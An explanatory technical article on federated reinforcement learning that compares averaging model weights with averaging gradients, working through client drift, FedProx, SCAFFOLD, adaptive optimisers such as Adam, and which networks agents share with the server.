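# Federated Averaging in Reinforcement Learning: Averaging Weights or Averaging Gradients

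## What do federated agents share?

Federated averaging trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate machines. Each machine improves its own copy of the model on its own data, a central server averages the copies, and every machine continues from the average. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phone tasks such as predicting the next word a person will type. Federated reinforcement learning applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The machines are then agents, such as robots in a hundred different homes, and each agent has its own copy of the model and its own experience.

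The model is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, θ. Training computes a gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the model's error would grow if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. An agent can share what it has learned in two ways. It can send its gradient, so that one step uses the average gradient of all the agents, or it can take many steps alone and send the resulting weights.

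### One robot learning by trial and error

Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *DD-PPO*, trained simulated robots to cross houses they had never entered. Each robot starts at a random spot and must reach a point some metres north and east of it, using a camera, GPS and a compass but no map. At every time step, the robot's *state* is, in this task, effectively what its sensors show, and it picks one of four *actions*: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, or stop. The simulator then returns a *reward*, a number equal here to how much closer the robot has come to the goal along the shortest walkable route, minus 0.01 per step. Moving 0.25 metres straight towards the goal gives 0.24, and turning on the spot gives −0.01. A robot that stops within 0.2 metres of the goal also earns a bonus of up to 2.5, which shrinks with any detour and is halved if the path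 is twice as long as necessary.

The robot's *policy* π is its rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with a high *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on,

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ (0.99 in this task) makes distant rewards count a little less than near ones. Two kinds of forecast help. The *value function* V(s) is the return that the robot can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a now and keeps to its policy afterwards. Say the robot stands at a fork, where turning left leads to an average return of 1.8 and going forward to 1.2. Those are the two Q-values. If the policy picks each action half the time, the value of the fork is 1.5, and turning left has an *advantage* of 0.3.

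Many algorithms learn the Q-function and let the policy follow from it: in each state, take the action with the highest Q-value. Q-learning does this by nudging Q(s,a) towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that holds the Q-function and trains in this way. Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. As Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, a *policy gradient* method moves the weights in the direction

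$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_t - V(s_t)\big),$$

which makes an action more probable when it turned out better than the forecast and less probable when it turned out worse. The policy network is the *actor* and the network that supplies V is the *critic*, hence the name actor-critic.

Algorithms also differ in which experience they can use. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, including an outdated version of its own. Q-learning is off-policy because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the robot did next. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only about the policy that is currently acting. Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025) give Sarsa as the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Sarsa's target uses the action the agent took next, and the two updates are otherwise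 the same. In practice, an off-policy robot keeps its old trips in a *replay memory* and trains on random samples from it, while an on-policy robot learns from its latest trips and then discards them. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the on-policy method that Wijmans and colleagues used, makes several updates from each batch of trips before discarding it, and limits how far those updates can shift the probability of any action.

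### Parallel learners that shared gradients

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports that a single DQN needed 12 to 14 days on one graphics processor (GPU) to learn one Atari game. To speed up training, the team spread the work over a cluster at Google DeepMind. Their system, Gorila, ran 100 agents, each playing its own copy of the same game. Each agent computed gradients from its own replay memory and sent them to a parameter server, a master copy of the network split over 31 machines. The server applied gradients as they arrived, without waiting for all the agents, and discarded any computed from weights that were too old. Gorila outscored the single-machine DQN on 41 of 49 games and reached its scores about ten times faster on most of them. In the version that the team tested, experience never left the machine that generated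 it. They chose this arrangement because it was the simplest, not to protect privacy.

A year later, Mnih and colleagues replaced the cluster with one 16-core machine. Their best-known method, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), ran its agents as parallel threads, all updating one shared set of weights. They also dropped the replay memory. An agent's consecutive experiences are similar, and this correlation destabilizes the training of a neural network. A replay memory reduces the correlation by sampling at random from past experiences. Parallel agents also reduce it, because at any moment they are in different states. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, still explains A3C's stability this way. Using parallel agents helped on-policy methods most, since they cannot use a replay memory. *Acceleration for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Parallel and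 Distributed Computing* (2024), a survey, classifies Gorila as off-policy and A3C as on-policy, although Mnih and colleagues also ran Q-learning, an off-policy method, in the same framework.

DD-PPO, the system behind the robots above, also removed the server. Every agent collects trips with the current policy, computes a gradient, and exchanges it with all the others. Each agent then applies the average gradient to its own copy of the policy, so the copies, which start out identical, stay identical. Because the agents update together, the slowest one can delay the rest, and some simulated houses take far longer to render than others. Wijmans and colleagues therefore stopped the remaining agents' collection early once a set share of the agents, 60% in their preferred setting, had finished. The system ran 107 times as fast on 128 GPUs as on one. With 64 GPUs, the team gathered 2.5 billion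 steps of experience in under three days, and the resulting robot failed on about one test trip in a thousand.

All three systems assume that communication adds little overhead. Gorila's agents refreshed their weights from the server before every move, which is reasonable inside a data centre but infeasible for a hundred robots on home internet connections.

### Devices that shared weights

Google's researchers faced that second situation. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, first posted in 2016, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017) wanted to train on what people type and photograph on their phones. Because this data is sensitive and bulky, they proposed leaving it on the phone and sending only an update to the model, an approach they called federated learning. They expected phones to upload at 1 MB/s or less, to take part only while charging on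 unmetered wi-fi, and to manage a few rounds a day. Computing on the phone was a negligible burden by comparison, so they aimed to do more work on each device and communicate less often.

Their baseline, FedSGD, averages gradients. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current weights θ to a random selection of devices.
2. Each device i computes the gradient $g_i$ of its average error over all of its $n_i$ examples.
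3. The devices send their gradients back, and the server makes one update, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} g_i$, where n is the number of examples on all of these devices together.

In federated averaging (FedAvg), each device downloads the model and makes $E$ passes over its $n_i$ examples in batches of $B$, updating its copy after every batch, for a total of $H = E n_i / B$ local steps. It then uploads its weights $\theta_i$, and the server sets $\theta \leftarrow \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\theta_i$, so a device with twice the data has twice the influence. If each device takes a single step over all its data, FedAvg and FedSGD produce the same model.

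McMahan and colleagues reported that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent to reach a fixed accuracy. The FedAvg figures below come from the best setting they reported for each task.

| Task | How the data lay on the devices | FedSGD rounds | FedAvg rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 99% accuracy | Shuffled evenly | 626 | 18 | 35× |
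| Handwritten digits, 99% accuracy | Mostly two digits per device | 483 | 173 | 2.8× |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | Shuffled evenly | 2,488 | 192 | 13× |
| Next character in Shakespeare, 54% | One speaking role per device | 3,906 | 41 | 95× |
| Next word in social-media posts, 10.5% | One author per device | 820 | 35 | 23× |

The second row falls well outside the advertised range. When most devices held examples of only two digits, several settings of FedAvg did worse than FedSGD. With five full-batch steps per round, FedAvg took 1,000 rounds where FedSGD took 483. The best setting took 173 rounds but made 20 passes over the local data in each, or 3,460 passes in all, about seven times as many as FedSGD needed. On the Shakespeare plays, uneven data helped, and the team guessed that a few roles with many lines made long local training worthwhile. Training for very many passes between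 averagings could still make progress stall or reverse.

The two lines of work were never fully separate. Nair and colleagues mention a 2008 system by Grounds and Kudenko, in which machines running Sarsa in parallel sent each other changes to their weights, mostly the largest ones. McMahan and colleagues credit earlier teams that averaged locally trained speech-recognition and perceptron models on clusters of at most 16 workers. The new step in 2016 was to apply this averaging to large numbers of unreliable devices with unequal data.

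### What acting changes

McMahan and colleagues assumed that each device holds a fixed dataset, and set aside the case where data come and go. In reinforcement learning that case is the normal one. A phone's photographs stay the same whatever the model makes of them, so the quantity to minimise is an average over fixed examples. A robot's objective is

$$J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(\tau)],$$

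the expected return R(τ) over trips τ that the policy itself generates. The weights θ determine how good a trip is expected to be and also which trips occur. Nair and colleagues single out this influence of the agent on its own training data as unique to reinforcement learning.

If a robot's policy comes to avoid narrow doorways, its new experience soon contains none, and the robot has little chance to discover that they were passable. After a hundred robots take H local steps each, they follow slightly different policies and gather different kinds of experience, even if all the houses are identical. Shuffling the examples evenly, which gave the 35-fold saving on digits, doesn't solve this for long, because the data begin to diverge again as soon as the agents resume learning. Once the server has averaged the weights, the next trips come from a policy that no robot has followed before. An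 on-policy learner then has to collect new trips, while an off-policy learner can keep using its older ones.

On a phone, an extra local step takes a little computation on photographs that already exist. For an on-policy robot, extra steps soon require new trips through the house, which take time and cause wear. A method that saves communication rounds by doing more local work can therefore use more experience than the saved rounds justify. For this reason, researchers in federated reinforcement learning count samples of experience as well as rounds.

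### The first federated reinforcement learners

The two lines of work met slightly before 2019, the date usually given. *In-Edge AI* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting deep Q-learning agents on phones and base stations. The agents on phones would decide whether to run a computing task locally or send it to a nearby base station, and those on base stations would decide what content to store. FedAvg would merge the agents' networks. The paper gave the same reasons as McMahan and colleagues: sending raw experience would clog the wireless uplink and might compromise its owner's privacy.

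Several of the papers that followed in 2019 did not average weights. In January Zhuo, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had two agents exchange the outputs of their Q-networks, with random noise added to protect them. A small joint network combined the two sets of outputs into one Q-value per action. Cheruiyot and colleagues describe this as an average of value functions with coefficients proportional to sample counts, but the published algorithm contains no such average. In the same month Liu, Wang and Liu (2019), in *Lifelong Federated Reinforcement Learning*, had navigation robots upload whole Q-networks to a cloud server. The server generated artificial sensor readings, ran every network on them, and trained a new network to reproduce a blend of their scores. A network had more influence on a given reading when its scores separated the actions clearly.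 For example, scores of 20, 20, 100, 10 and 10 separate five actions much more clearly than scores of 85, 85, 84, 83 and 86. Liu and colleagues treated the result as a cautious starting point, which each robot had to train further in its own surroundings.

Others combined unmodified FedAvg with existing reinforcement learning algorithms. According to *Federated Offline Policy Optimization with Dual Regularization* (2024), Nadiger and colleagues combined it with DQN in 2019 to fit computer opponents to individual players of the video game Pong. In *Federated Transfer Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Liang and colleagues combined FedAvg with DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous controls such as steering. They linked radio-controlled model cars to a driving simulator so that experience from the simulator could help the physical cars. *Collaborative Yet Personalized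 Policy Training* (2026) still uses FedAvg with PPO as the baseline for a new method.

### Copies of one task, or one shared world

*Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two types of federated reinforcement learning, horizontal and vertical. In the horizontal type, each agent has its own environment, and its actions don't affect the others' environments. The agents have the same kinds of state and the same actions. Qi and colleagues give the example of cars in different cities, which all brake, accelerate and steer, though no single car meets every road and every kind of weather. The robots in separate homes and Gorila's 100 copies of one Atari game are also horizontal cases.

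In the vertical case, the agents act in one shared environment, and each observes only part of it. Qi and colleagues describe a small power grid in which households know the charge of their own batteries, the power company knows total consumption, and a solar operator knows how much its panels generate. Each party's actions change the environment for the others. The method of Zhuo and colleagues also addresses the vertical case. In their hospital example, one agent has a patient's heart trace, another has the patient's brain recording, and only one of them learns the outcome of the treatment.

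Averaging networks entry by entry fits the horizontal case, because the networks must have the same shape and an input must mean the same thing in each of them. A network that reads heart traces and one that reads brain recordings have no corresponding weights to average. Horizontal agents need only one good policy between them, and the others' experience helps each agent find it sooner. They don't work as a team, whereas multi-agent reinforcement learning more often studies agents that cooperate or compete within one environment, where each must account for what the others do.

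### Experience, outputs, gradients, weights

The most direct thing to share is the experience itself. Any off-policy learner can train on it, and the agents' networks can differ. But *Federated Reinforcement Distillation with Proxy Experience Memory* (Cha, Park and colleagues, 2019) points out that the server then learns every state an agent has visited and how the agent responded there. For the household robots, that would mean footage of the inside of people's homes. Experience can also be much larger than the network trained on it. The replay memory of Nair and colleagues held one million frames of 84 by 84 pixels, about 7 GB at one byte per pixel, while their Q-network had roughly 1.7 million weights, less than 7 MB at four bytes each.

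A network's outputs are the action probabilities or Q-values it computes for a given state. Agents that share outputs can have networks of different shapes, as they did in the work of Liu and colleagues, but they must agree on which states to compare. Cha and colleagues divided the possible states into fixed cells, and each agent sent its average action probabilities for every cell it had visited. On CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, their agents needed about as many attempts as agents that shared weights, and results varied less from run to run. But when agents exchanged outputs every 10 attempts without first training alone, adding agents made learning worse. Dividing each of CartPole's four state variables into 100 intervals already makes 100 million cells, so a fixed grid of this kind could not cover camera images.

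Agents can average gradients or weights only if their networks have the same architecture. Both kinds of message are the same size, because a gradient has one entry per weight, so the saving that McMahan and colleagues found came from sending fewer messages. Agents that share gradients must communicate at every update, which keeps their copies of the network equal. Agents that share weights can make H updates without communicating, but during that time their copies diverge, and so does the experience they gather.

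## When do weight averaging and gradient averaging coincide?

With one local step per round (H = 1), averaging weights gives the same model as averaging gradients, and the proof takes one line. All N agents start the round from the same weights θ. Agent i computes its gradient $g_i$ there and takes one plain step, $\theta_i = \theta - \eta g_i$. The server averages the results with coefficients $p_i$ that add up to 1:

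$$\sum_i p_i\theta_i = \sum_i p_i(\theta - \eta g_i) = \theta - \eta\sum_i p_i g_i.$$

The right-hand side is the gradient-averaging update. McMahan and colleagues arrived at FedAvg from this identity by letting each device repeat the local step before the server averages the weights.

The proof still holds if $g_i$ is a noisy policy gradient from a single trip or a Q-learning update rather than a gradient from a fixed dataset, as long as both methods use the same $g_i$. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (Hagström, Garg and Oliveira, 2024) applies the same identity to the actor and the critic.

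The proof requires a common starting point, a single step, a shared learning rate, and a step proportional to the gradient. If agents start from different weights, the average of those weights replaces θ, and for neural networks that average can be arbitrarily bad. Breaking any of the other three conditions also changes the result, even in a model with a single weight.

### Several local steps

Suppose agent 1's loss is ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and agent 2's loss is ½·3(θ − 4)², which is lowest at 4 and three times as steep. Their gradients are θ and 3(θ − 4). The average loss is lowest where the gradients cancel:

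$$\theta + 3(\theta - 4) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = 3.$$

This joint optimum lies closer to 4 because the same error costs agent 2 three times as much.

With η = 0.1, each local step multiplies agent 1's distance from 0 by 0.9 and agent 2's distance from 4 by 0.7. After H steps the two copies are

$$\theta_1 = 0.9^H\,\theta, \qquad \theta_2 = 4 + 0.7^H(\theta - 4).$$

Training settles at the value that a whole round leaves unchanged, where θ = ½(θ₁ + θ₂). Solving for θ gives this fixed point:

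$$\theta^* = \frac{4\,(1-0.7^H)}{(1-0.9^H)+(1-0.7^H)}.$$

| Local steps H | Model settles at | Share of the remaining gap closed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.68 | 62% |
| 10 | 2.39 | 81% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 99.7% |
| No limit | 2 | 100% |

The formula is an average of the agents' own optima, 0 and 4, in which each optimum counts in proportion to the fraction of the distance to it that its agent covers in one round. After one step those fractions are 0.1 and 0.3, the same ratio as the steepness of the losses, so the formula gives the joint optimum. After very many steps both agents reach their own optima and both fractions are 1, so agent 2's steeper loss no longer counts for more and the server averages 0 and 4 to get 2. If the two losses were equally steep, the fractions would be equal for every H and the model would settle at the joint optimum, however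 far apart the agents' own optima were.

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this movement of the copies towards their own optima *client drift*. They prove that it persists even without noise, when every agent takes part and computes exact gradients. Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, derive the general version of the formula above for least-squares problems with any number of weights. They also note that when all the agents' losses share a minimum, the copies have no separate optima to drift towards. They consider this case unrealistic, and point out that such agents would gain little from federating. Malekmohammadi, Shaloudegi and colleagues (2021), in *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning*, disagree. They argue that large networks often fit every user's data perfectly, and that federated training is still useful then because it picks out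 a model that works for all users at once.

Drift also shows in what the agents upload. Let Δ be the average change in weights over a round, $\Delta = \sum_i p_i(\theta_i - \theta)$. Weight averaging is then the update θ ← θ + Δ. Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, read this as a gradient step by the server with learning rate 1, in which −Δ stands in for the gradient. Hence the name *pseudo-gradient*. Written out,

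$$-\Delta = \eta \sum_i p_i \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} g_i\big(\theta_i^{(h)}\big),$$

where $\theta_i^{(h)}$ is agent i's copy after h local steps. With H = 1 this is η times the average gradient at θ. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) recovers FedSGD by also setting the local learning rate to 1, which makes the pseudo-gradient equal to the average gradient. With more steps, the sum includes gradients from places that only one agent's copy has visited. At the joint optimum, θ = 3, the true gradients are 3 and −3 and cancel. Ten local steps from there take agent 1 to 1.05 and agent 2 to 3.97, with an average of 2.51. The pseudo-gradient is therefore 0.49 at a point where the true gradient is zero.

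Since the server treats −Δ as a gradient, it can use a different learning rate or a more elaborate optimiser. Reddi and colleagues call this family of methods FedOpt, and DiLoCo, a method for training language models across poorly connected machines, has the same structure. One reason to run the elaborate optimiser on the server, according to *FDA-Opt* (2025), is that devices usually have too little data for reliable statistics and often keep no memory between rounds, whereas the server receives every update and can store statistics between rounds. A better server optimiser can speed up training, but it doesn't remove the bias. In the example with H = 10, Δ is zero at 2.39, so the model stays there whatever the server does with Δ. *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies* (2026) also concludes that adaptive server methods do not address drift during local training.

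A smaller local step size reduces the bias. With H = 10 and η = 0.01, the example settles at 2.93, but each round closes only 18% of the gap, slightly less than a single step at η = 0.1, so the local steps no longer save communication. Malekmohammadi and colleagues show that, for small η, the fixed point on least-squares problems depends almost entirely on the product η(H − 1). They found the same pattern in experiments with logistic regression, but the product did not predict the results well for a neural network trained for 200 rounds.

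Whether the bias matters depends on how long training lasts. In the example, starting from 0 with η = 0.1, the model with H = 10 is closer to 3 than the model with H = 1 for the first seven rounds. From the eighth round on, it is further away. A natural schedule therefore starts with large local steps and shrinks them. Reddi and colleagues note that the local learning rate has to shrink, because drift does not vanish while that rate is constant, regardless of the server's rate.

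Missing the minimum of the joint training loss may not matter much, since that minimum is itself only an estimate from limited data. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) reports simulations in which FedAvg with 5 or 10 local steps missed the minimum but came almost as close to the true parameters as ordinary gradient descent. This is reassuring when all agents share the same true parameters, but less so when they have different goals, as the two agents in the example do.

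### Correcting the drift

One remedy is to keep the copies close to the global model. In FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, agent i minimises

$$f_i(\theta_i) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta_i - \theta\rVert^2,$$

its own loss $f_i$ plus a *proximal term*, a penalty that grows with the distance from the weights the server sent. The constant μ sets the strength of the pull, and μ = 0 with plain gradient steps gives FedAvg back. An agent can then take many steps without wandering far, and a slow device can stop early and still send something useful.

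FedProx reduces the bias without removing it. If both agents in the example minimise their penalised losses exactly, the model settles at 2.4 for μ = 1 and at 2.87 for μ = 10. The stronger pull also slows learning, and with μ = 10 a round closes only 16% of the gap. Pathak and Wainwright conclude that FedProx doesn't solve the original problem. Malekmohammadi and colleagues agree for a constant μ, but show that on convex losses the average of the models over time reaches the right answer if the pull strengthens at a suitable rate during training.

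Li and colleagues report that FedProx improved accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in their most uneven settings. That gain reflects both FedProx's proximal term and its use of partial work from devices that don't finish in time, which their version of FedAvg discards.

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of each local step. Agent i keeps a *control variate* $c_i$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps their average c. A local step becomes

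$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\big(g_i(\theta_i) - c_i + c\big).$$

Each agent corrects its gradient by subtracting its own pull, $c_i$, and adding the average pull of all the agents, $c$. At the joint optimum of the example, $c_1 = 3$, $c_2 = -3$ and $c = 0$, so agent 1's corrected gradient is 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. Agent 2's is also zero, so neither copy moves, however many steps they take. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as one that cancels each agent's gradient at the joint optimum, so that all the agents head for the same point.

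The agents don't know those gradients in advance, so they estimate them during training. After H steps, the distance an agent has moved, divided by Hη, is the average of its corrected gradients. Undoing the correction gives the average raw gradient of the round, which becomes the new $c_i$ without extra computation.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten characters divided among 100 agents, with 20 active in each round. The table gives the number of rounds a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy.

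| Method | Local steps | Data sorted by character | 10% shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient averaging | 1 | 317 | 365 | 416 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 258 | 74 | 83 |
| FedAvg | 100 | over 1,000 | 18 | 4 |
| FedProx | 5 | over 1,000 | 979 | 459 |
| FedProx | 100 | over 1,000 | 916 | 351 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 77 | 62 | 60 |
| SCAFFOLD | 100 | 266 | 11 | 4 |

With sorted data, FedAvg still beat gradient averaging with 5 local steps per agent but lost badly with 100. Shuffling a tenth of the data was enough to make 100 steps worthwhile. FedProx performed poorly, but the team fixed μ at 1 and acknowledged that tuning it could help.

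SCAFFOLD needed the fewest rounds in most settings, but its agents upload a change in $c_i$ along with the change in weights, so each round takes twice as much communication. Its 266 rounds on sorted data therefore use more bytes than gradient averaging's 317, and its 11 rounds on slightly shuffled data use more than FedAvg's 18. Its advantage is clearest with very uneven data and few local steps. The agents must also store $c_i$ between rounds, which is why Reddi and colleagues rule SCAFFOLD out for phones, though a fixed fleet of robots could store it.

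### Unequal and adaptive step sizes

*Federated Learning as a Mean-Field Game* (Mehrjou, 2021) lists as an advantage of weight averaging that agents can use different learning rates. But different rates change the agents' relative influence, even with one local step. If agent i uses rate $\eta_i$, the averaged model is $\theta - \sum_i p_i\eta_i g_i$, so doubling an agent's rate doubles the weight on its gradient. Doubling agent 1's rate in the example moves the fixed point from 3 to 2.4. Halving both rates afterwards doesn't move it back, because the fixed point depends only on their ratio.

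Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, in effect gives every agent its own learning rate for every weight. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At the first step, after the correction, $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$. The fraction is then g/|g|, which is +1 or −1, so the weight moves by almost exactly η whatever the size of the gradient.

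Suppose two agents have gradients of +10 and −1 for the same weight. If they average gradients first, the mean is 4.5 and a first Adam step lowers the weight by about the learning rate, η. If each takes its own first Adam step and the server averages the resulting weights, the two steps cancel and the weight barely changes. With a third agent whose gradient is −1, the two methods move the weight in opposite directions. The mean gradient is still positive, at 2.67, so gradient averaging lowers the weight by about η, while averaging the three local steps raises it by about η/3. The local steps are all about the same size, so each agent has equal influence on the average regardless of how large its gradient is.

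In reinforcement learning, the policy gradient is proportional to the advantage, so its size depends on the scale of the rewards. A household robot whose reward measures progress in centimetres has gradients 100 times as large as those of an identical robot whose reward uses metres. If the server averages their gradients, the first robot's gradient determines nearly all of each update. Local Adam removes this imbalance, which helps if the rewards differ only in their units. But if one robot's rewards are larger because more is at stake in its home, local Adam removes that difference too, and the agents no longer maximise their average return.

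The resulting bias does not shrink with the learning rate. Suppose the two agents with losses ½θ² and ½·3(θ − 4)² take one Adam step per round and start each round with fresh running averages. Between 0 and 4, agent 1 steps down by η and agent 2 steps up by η, so an averaged model that starts at 1 stays at 1, however small η is. Real gradients are noisy, so training rarely freezes like this, but *Local Adaptivity in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports a bias of the same kind with AdaGrad, a related optimiser. On a problem with two weights, local AdaGrad learned faster than FedAvg with plain steps but settled far from the joint optimum, and lowering the learning rate did not help.

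In practice the speed often outweighs the bias. Wang and colleagues report that local adaptive optimisers train faster and reach higher test accuracy on realistic tasks. Hagström and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning. They trained agents to control the cooling of 11 simulated data centres in different climates, then tested the shared policy on a twelfth, in Helsinki. With local Adam the policy used 0.919 GWh a year, against 0.927 GWh with plain local steps, and it left the comfortable temperature range less often. Using Adam on the server as well did not improve the results. All 11 agents had the same reward function, though, so the experiment did not test agents with different reward scales.

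Agents can recover most of the equivalence by sharing v. If they all divide by the same number, each step is again proportional to the gradient, and the one-line proof works weight by weight. Sharing v in full would double the upload, because it has one entry per weight. In *FedAdamW*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) therefore divide the network into blocks and have each agent send one average of v per block. Agents start the next round from the combined values and update them locally, so the match is only approximate. The method also adds the previous round's average direction to each local step, because they found that local training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, drifts more than plain local steps on uneven data.

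### Two names that change places

In the paper that introduced both names, FedAvg averages weights and FedSGD averages gradients, but later papers do not always follow this usage. In *AVDDPG*, a study of self-driving vehicles that follow one another in a line, Boin, Lei and Yang (2022) write that FedAvg averages gradients. They contrast it with the method Liang and colleagues used on model cars, which averages weights, although Liang and colleagues used FedAvg. Pathak and Wainwright do the reverse, using the name FedSGD for training with several local steps between averagings.

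Weight averaging and gradient averaging are easy to confuse because they are identical at H = 1. The term "pseudo-gradient", used for an agent's change in weights, adds to the confusion. Many systems have agents upload this change instead of the weights themselves, and the server already knows θ, so it can compute either from the other. An agent that takes ten local steps and uploads the change is still doing weight averaging.

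The gradient averaging that Boin and colleagues tested is not FedSGD either. Each vehicle starts with its own networks and trains them alone between averagings. At each averaging, the vehicles upload gradients computed on their own copies, and each vehicle applies the average to its own copy. The vehicles never share a common θ, so weight averaging and gradient averaging are not equivalent even for a single step. If the vehicles take plain gradient steps, the average gradient shifts every copy by the same amount and does not change the differences between them.

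## What does the server do in a synchronous round?

A synchronous round has seven steps:

1. The server sends the global weights θ to all N agents, or to a selection of them.
2. Each agent acts in its own environment and updates its copy of the model H times.
3. Each agent uploads its new weights, or the change in them, along with any figures the server needs for choosing coefficients.
4. The server waits until every selected agent has replied.
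5. It averages the uploads.
6. It computes the new global model, either by adopting the average or by passing the average change through an optimiser of its own.
7. It sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

With gradient averaging, an agent uploads a gradient and makes no local update. *Loss- and Reward-Weighting for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Holen, Knausgård and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. Every agent plays at least two episodes (complete attempts at the task) with the current policy and computes a PPO gradient from them. Because PPO reuses each batch, the agents exchange gradients with the server several times before collecting new data.

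### What to send and what to keep

Each phone in the original FedAvg experiments trained one network. A reinforcement learning agent usually holds several, along with other stored quantities, so somebody has to decide which of them the agents share. In *Beyond Easy Clients*, Tun, Thwal and colleagues (2026) used TD3, an off-policy actor-critic method, to train simulated wheeled robots to reach a goal among pillars. A TD3 agent has an actor, two critics, and a *target network* for each of these three, which is a copy that follows the original slowly and supplies the forecasts used in the learning targets. If the optimiser is Adam, the agent also stores the running averages m and v for every weight of the actor and the critics. At their network size, that makes twelve lists of nearly 100,000 numbers each, of which the robots uploaded only the actor.

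The replay memory stays on the robot to protect privacy and because it is large. Here it holds a million steps of about 250 numbers each, which take up 1 GB, roughly 2,500 times the size of the actor.

Whether to average the actor, the critic or both depends partly on the purpose. Tun and colleagues wanted one policy that would work in any building, so they had to average the actors. They did not average the critics. A critic predicts returns in one particular environment, and the same sensor readings can precede a high return in an empty room and a low one in a cluttered room. Pang, Ni and Zhong (2026), in *Personalized Observation Normalization for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Simulation Environments with Heterogeneity*, averaged both networks.

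*FAuNO* (Metelo, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) instead averages only the critics. Its agents run on computers in a simulated network, and each decides whether to process an incoming task itself or pass it to a neighbour. Each agent keeps its own actor because a strong server and a tiny computer need different policies. The table compares the options on a network of 23 machines. Under heavy load, tasks arrived four times as often as under light load.

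| What the server averaged | Did it wait for all agents? | Tasks finished, light load | Tasks finished, heavy load | Response time, heavy load (simulated ticks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | No | 97.3% | 92.0% | 262 |
| Critics | Yes | 97.5% | 86.8% | 223 |
| Actors and critics | No | 97.1% | 83.3% | 199 |
| Actors | No | 95.9% | 75.4% | 144 |

Metelo and colleagues attribute the poor result for actors to actors being sensitive to the weight changes that averaging causes. The response times in the lower rows are shorter partly because expired tasks don't count towards them. The ranking also depends on the network. On 10 randomly connected machines, all four variants finished between 54% and 57% of tasks under heavy load, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of about 5 points.

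Averaging critics can also hurt performance. *DeFRiS*, a scheduling system for connected devices, shares information about the direction of learning (*gradient tracking*) while each agent keeps its own value function. Performance fell when plain averaging of the critics replaced this approach, which *DeFRiS* (2026) attributes to each critic losing its knowledge of its local states. In *FedCritic-MIMO* (2026), a method for radio base stations, the stations share the main body of the critic but keep its final part and the actor local.

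Actors and critics can also follow different schedules. In *Single-Loop Federated Actor-Critic across Heterogeneous Environments* (2024), the agents train their critics locally and merge them over several rounds while the policy stays fixed. They then update the actor once, using the average of their update directions.

Target networks usually need no exchange. After every local update, a target network θ′ moves a small fraction κ of the way towards the network it copies:

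$$\theta' \leftarrow \kappa\,\theta + (1-\kappa)\,\theta'.$$

*FedFormer* (Hebert, Golab and colleagues, 2023) has agents exchange parts of their Q-networks but not their target networks, since the new Q-network gradually replaces those anyway. With an update rate of κ = 0.005 and 600 updates between exchanges, only 5% of the old target network remains by the next exchange. After ten updates 95% would remain, so with very short rounds an agent's targets come mostly from networks of earlier rounds.

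Adam's running averages, m of the gradients and v of their squares, pose a similar problem. An agent can discard them after each round, upload them, or keep them. *Solution-space heterogeneity shapes federated learning dynamics across partial differential equations* (2026), a study of supervised learning, analyses clients that keep both. Such an agent starts the next round from the global weights, but its m still reflects the direction its local weights were moving. With Adam's usual settings, the old gradients make up 35% of m after ten local steps and less than 1% after fifty, so keeping m matters mainly when rounds are short. The old values in v fade about a hundred times more slowly. Uploading both m and v would triple the traffic for each trained network.

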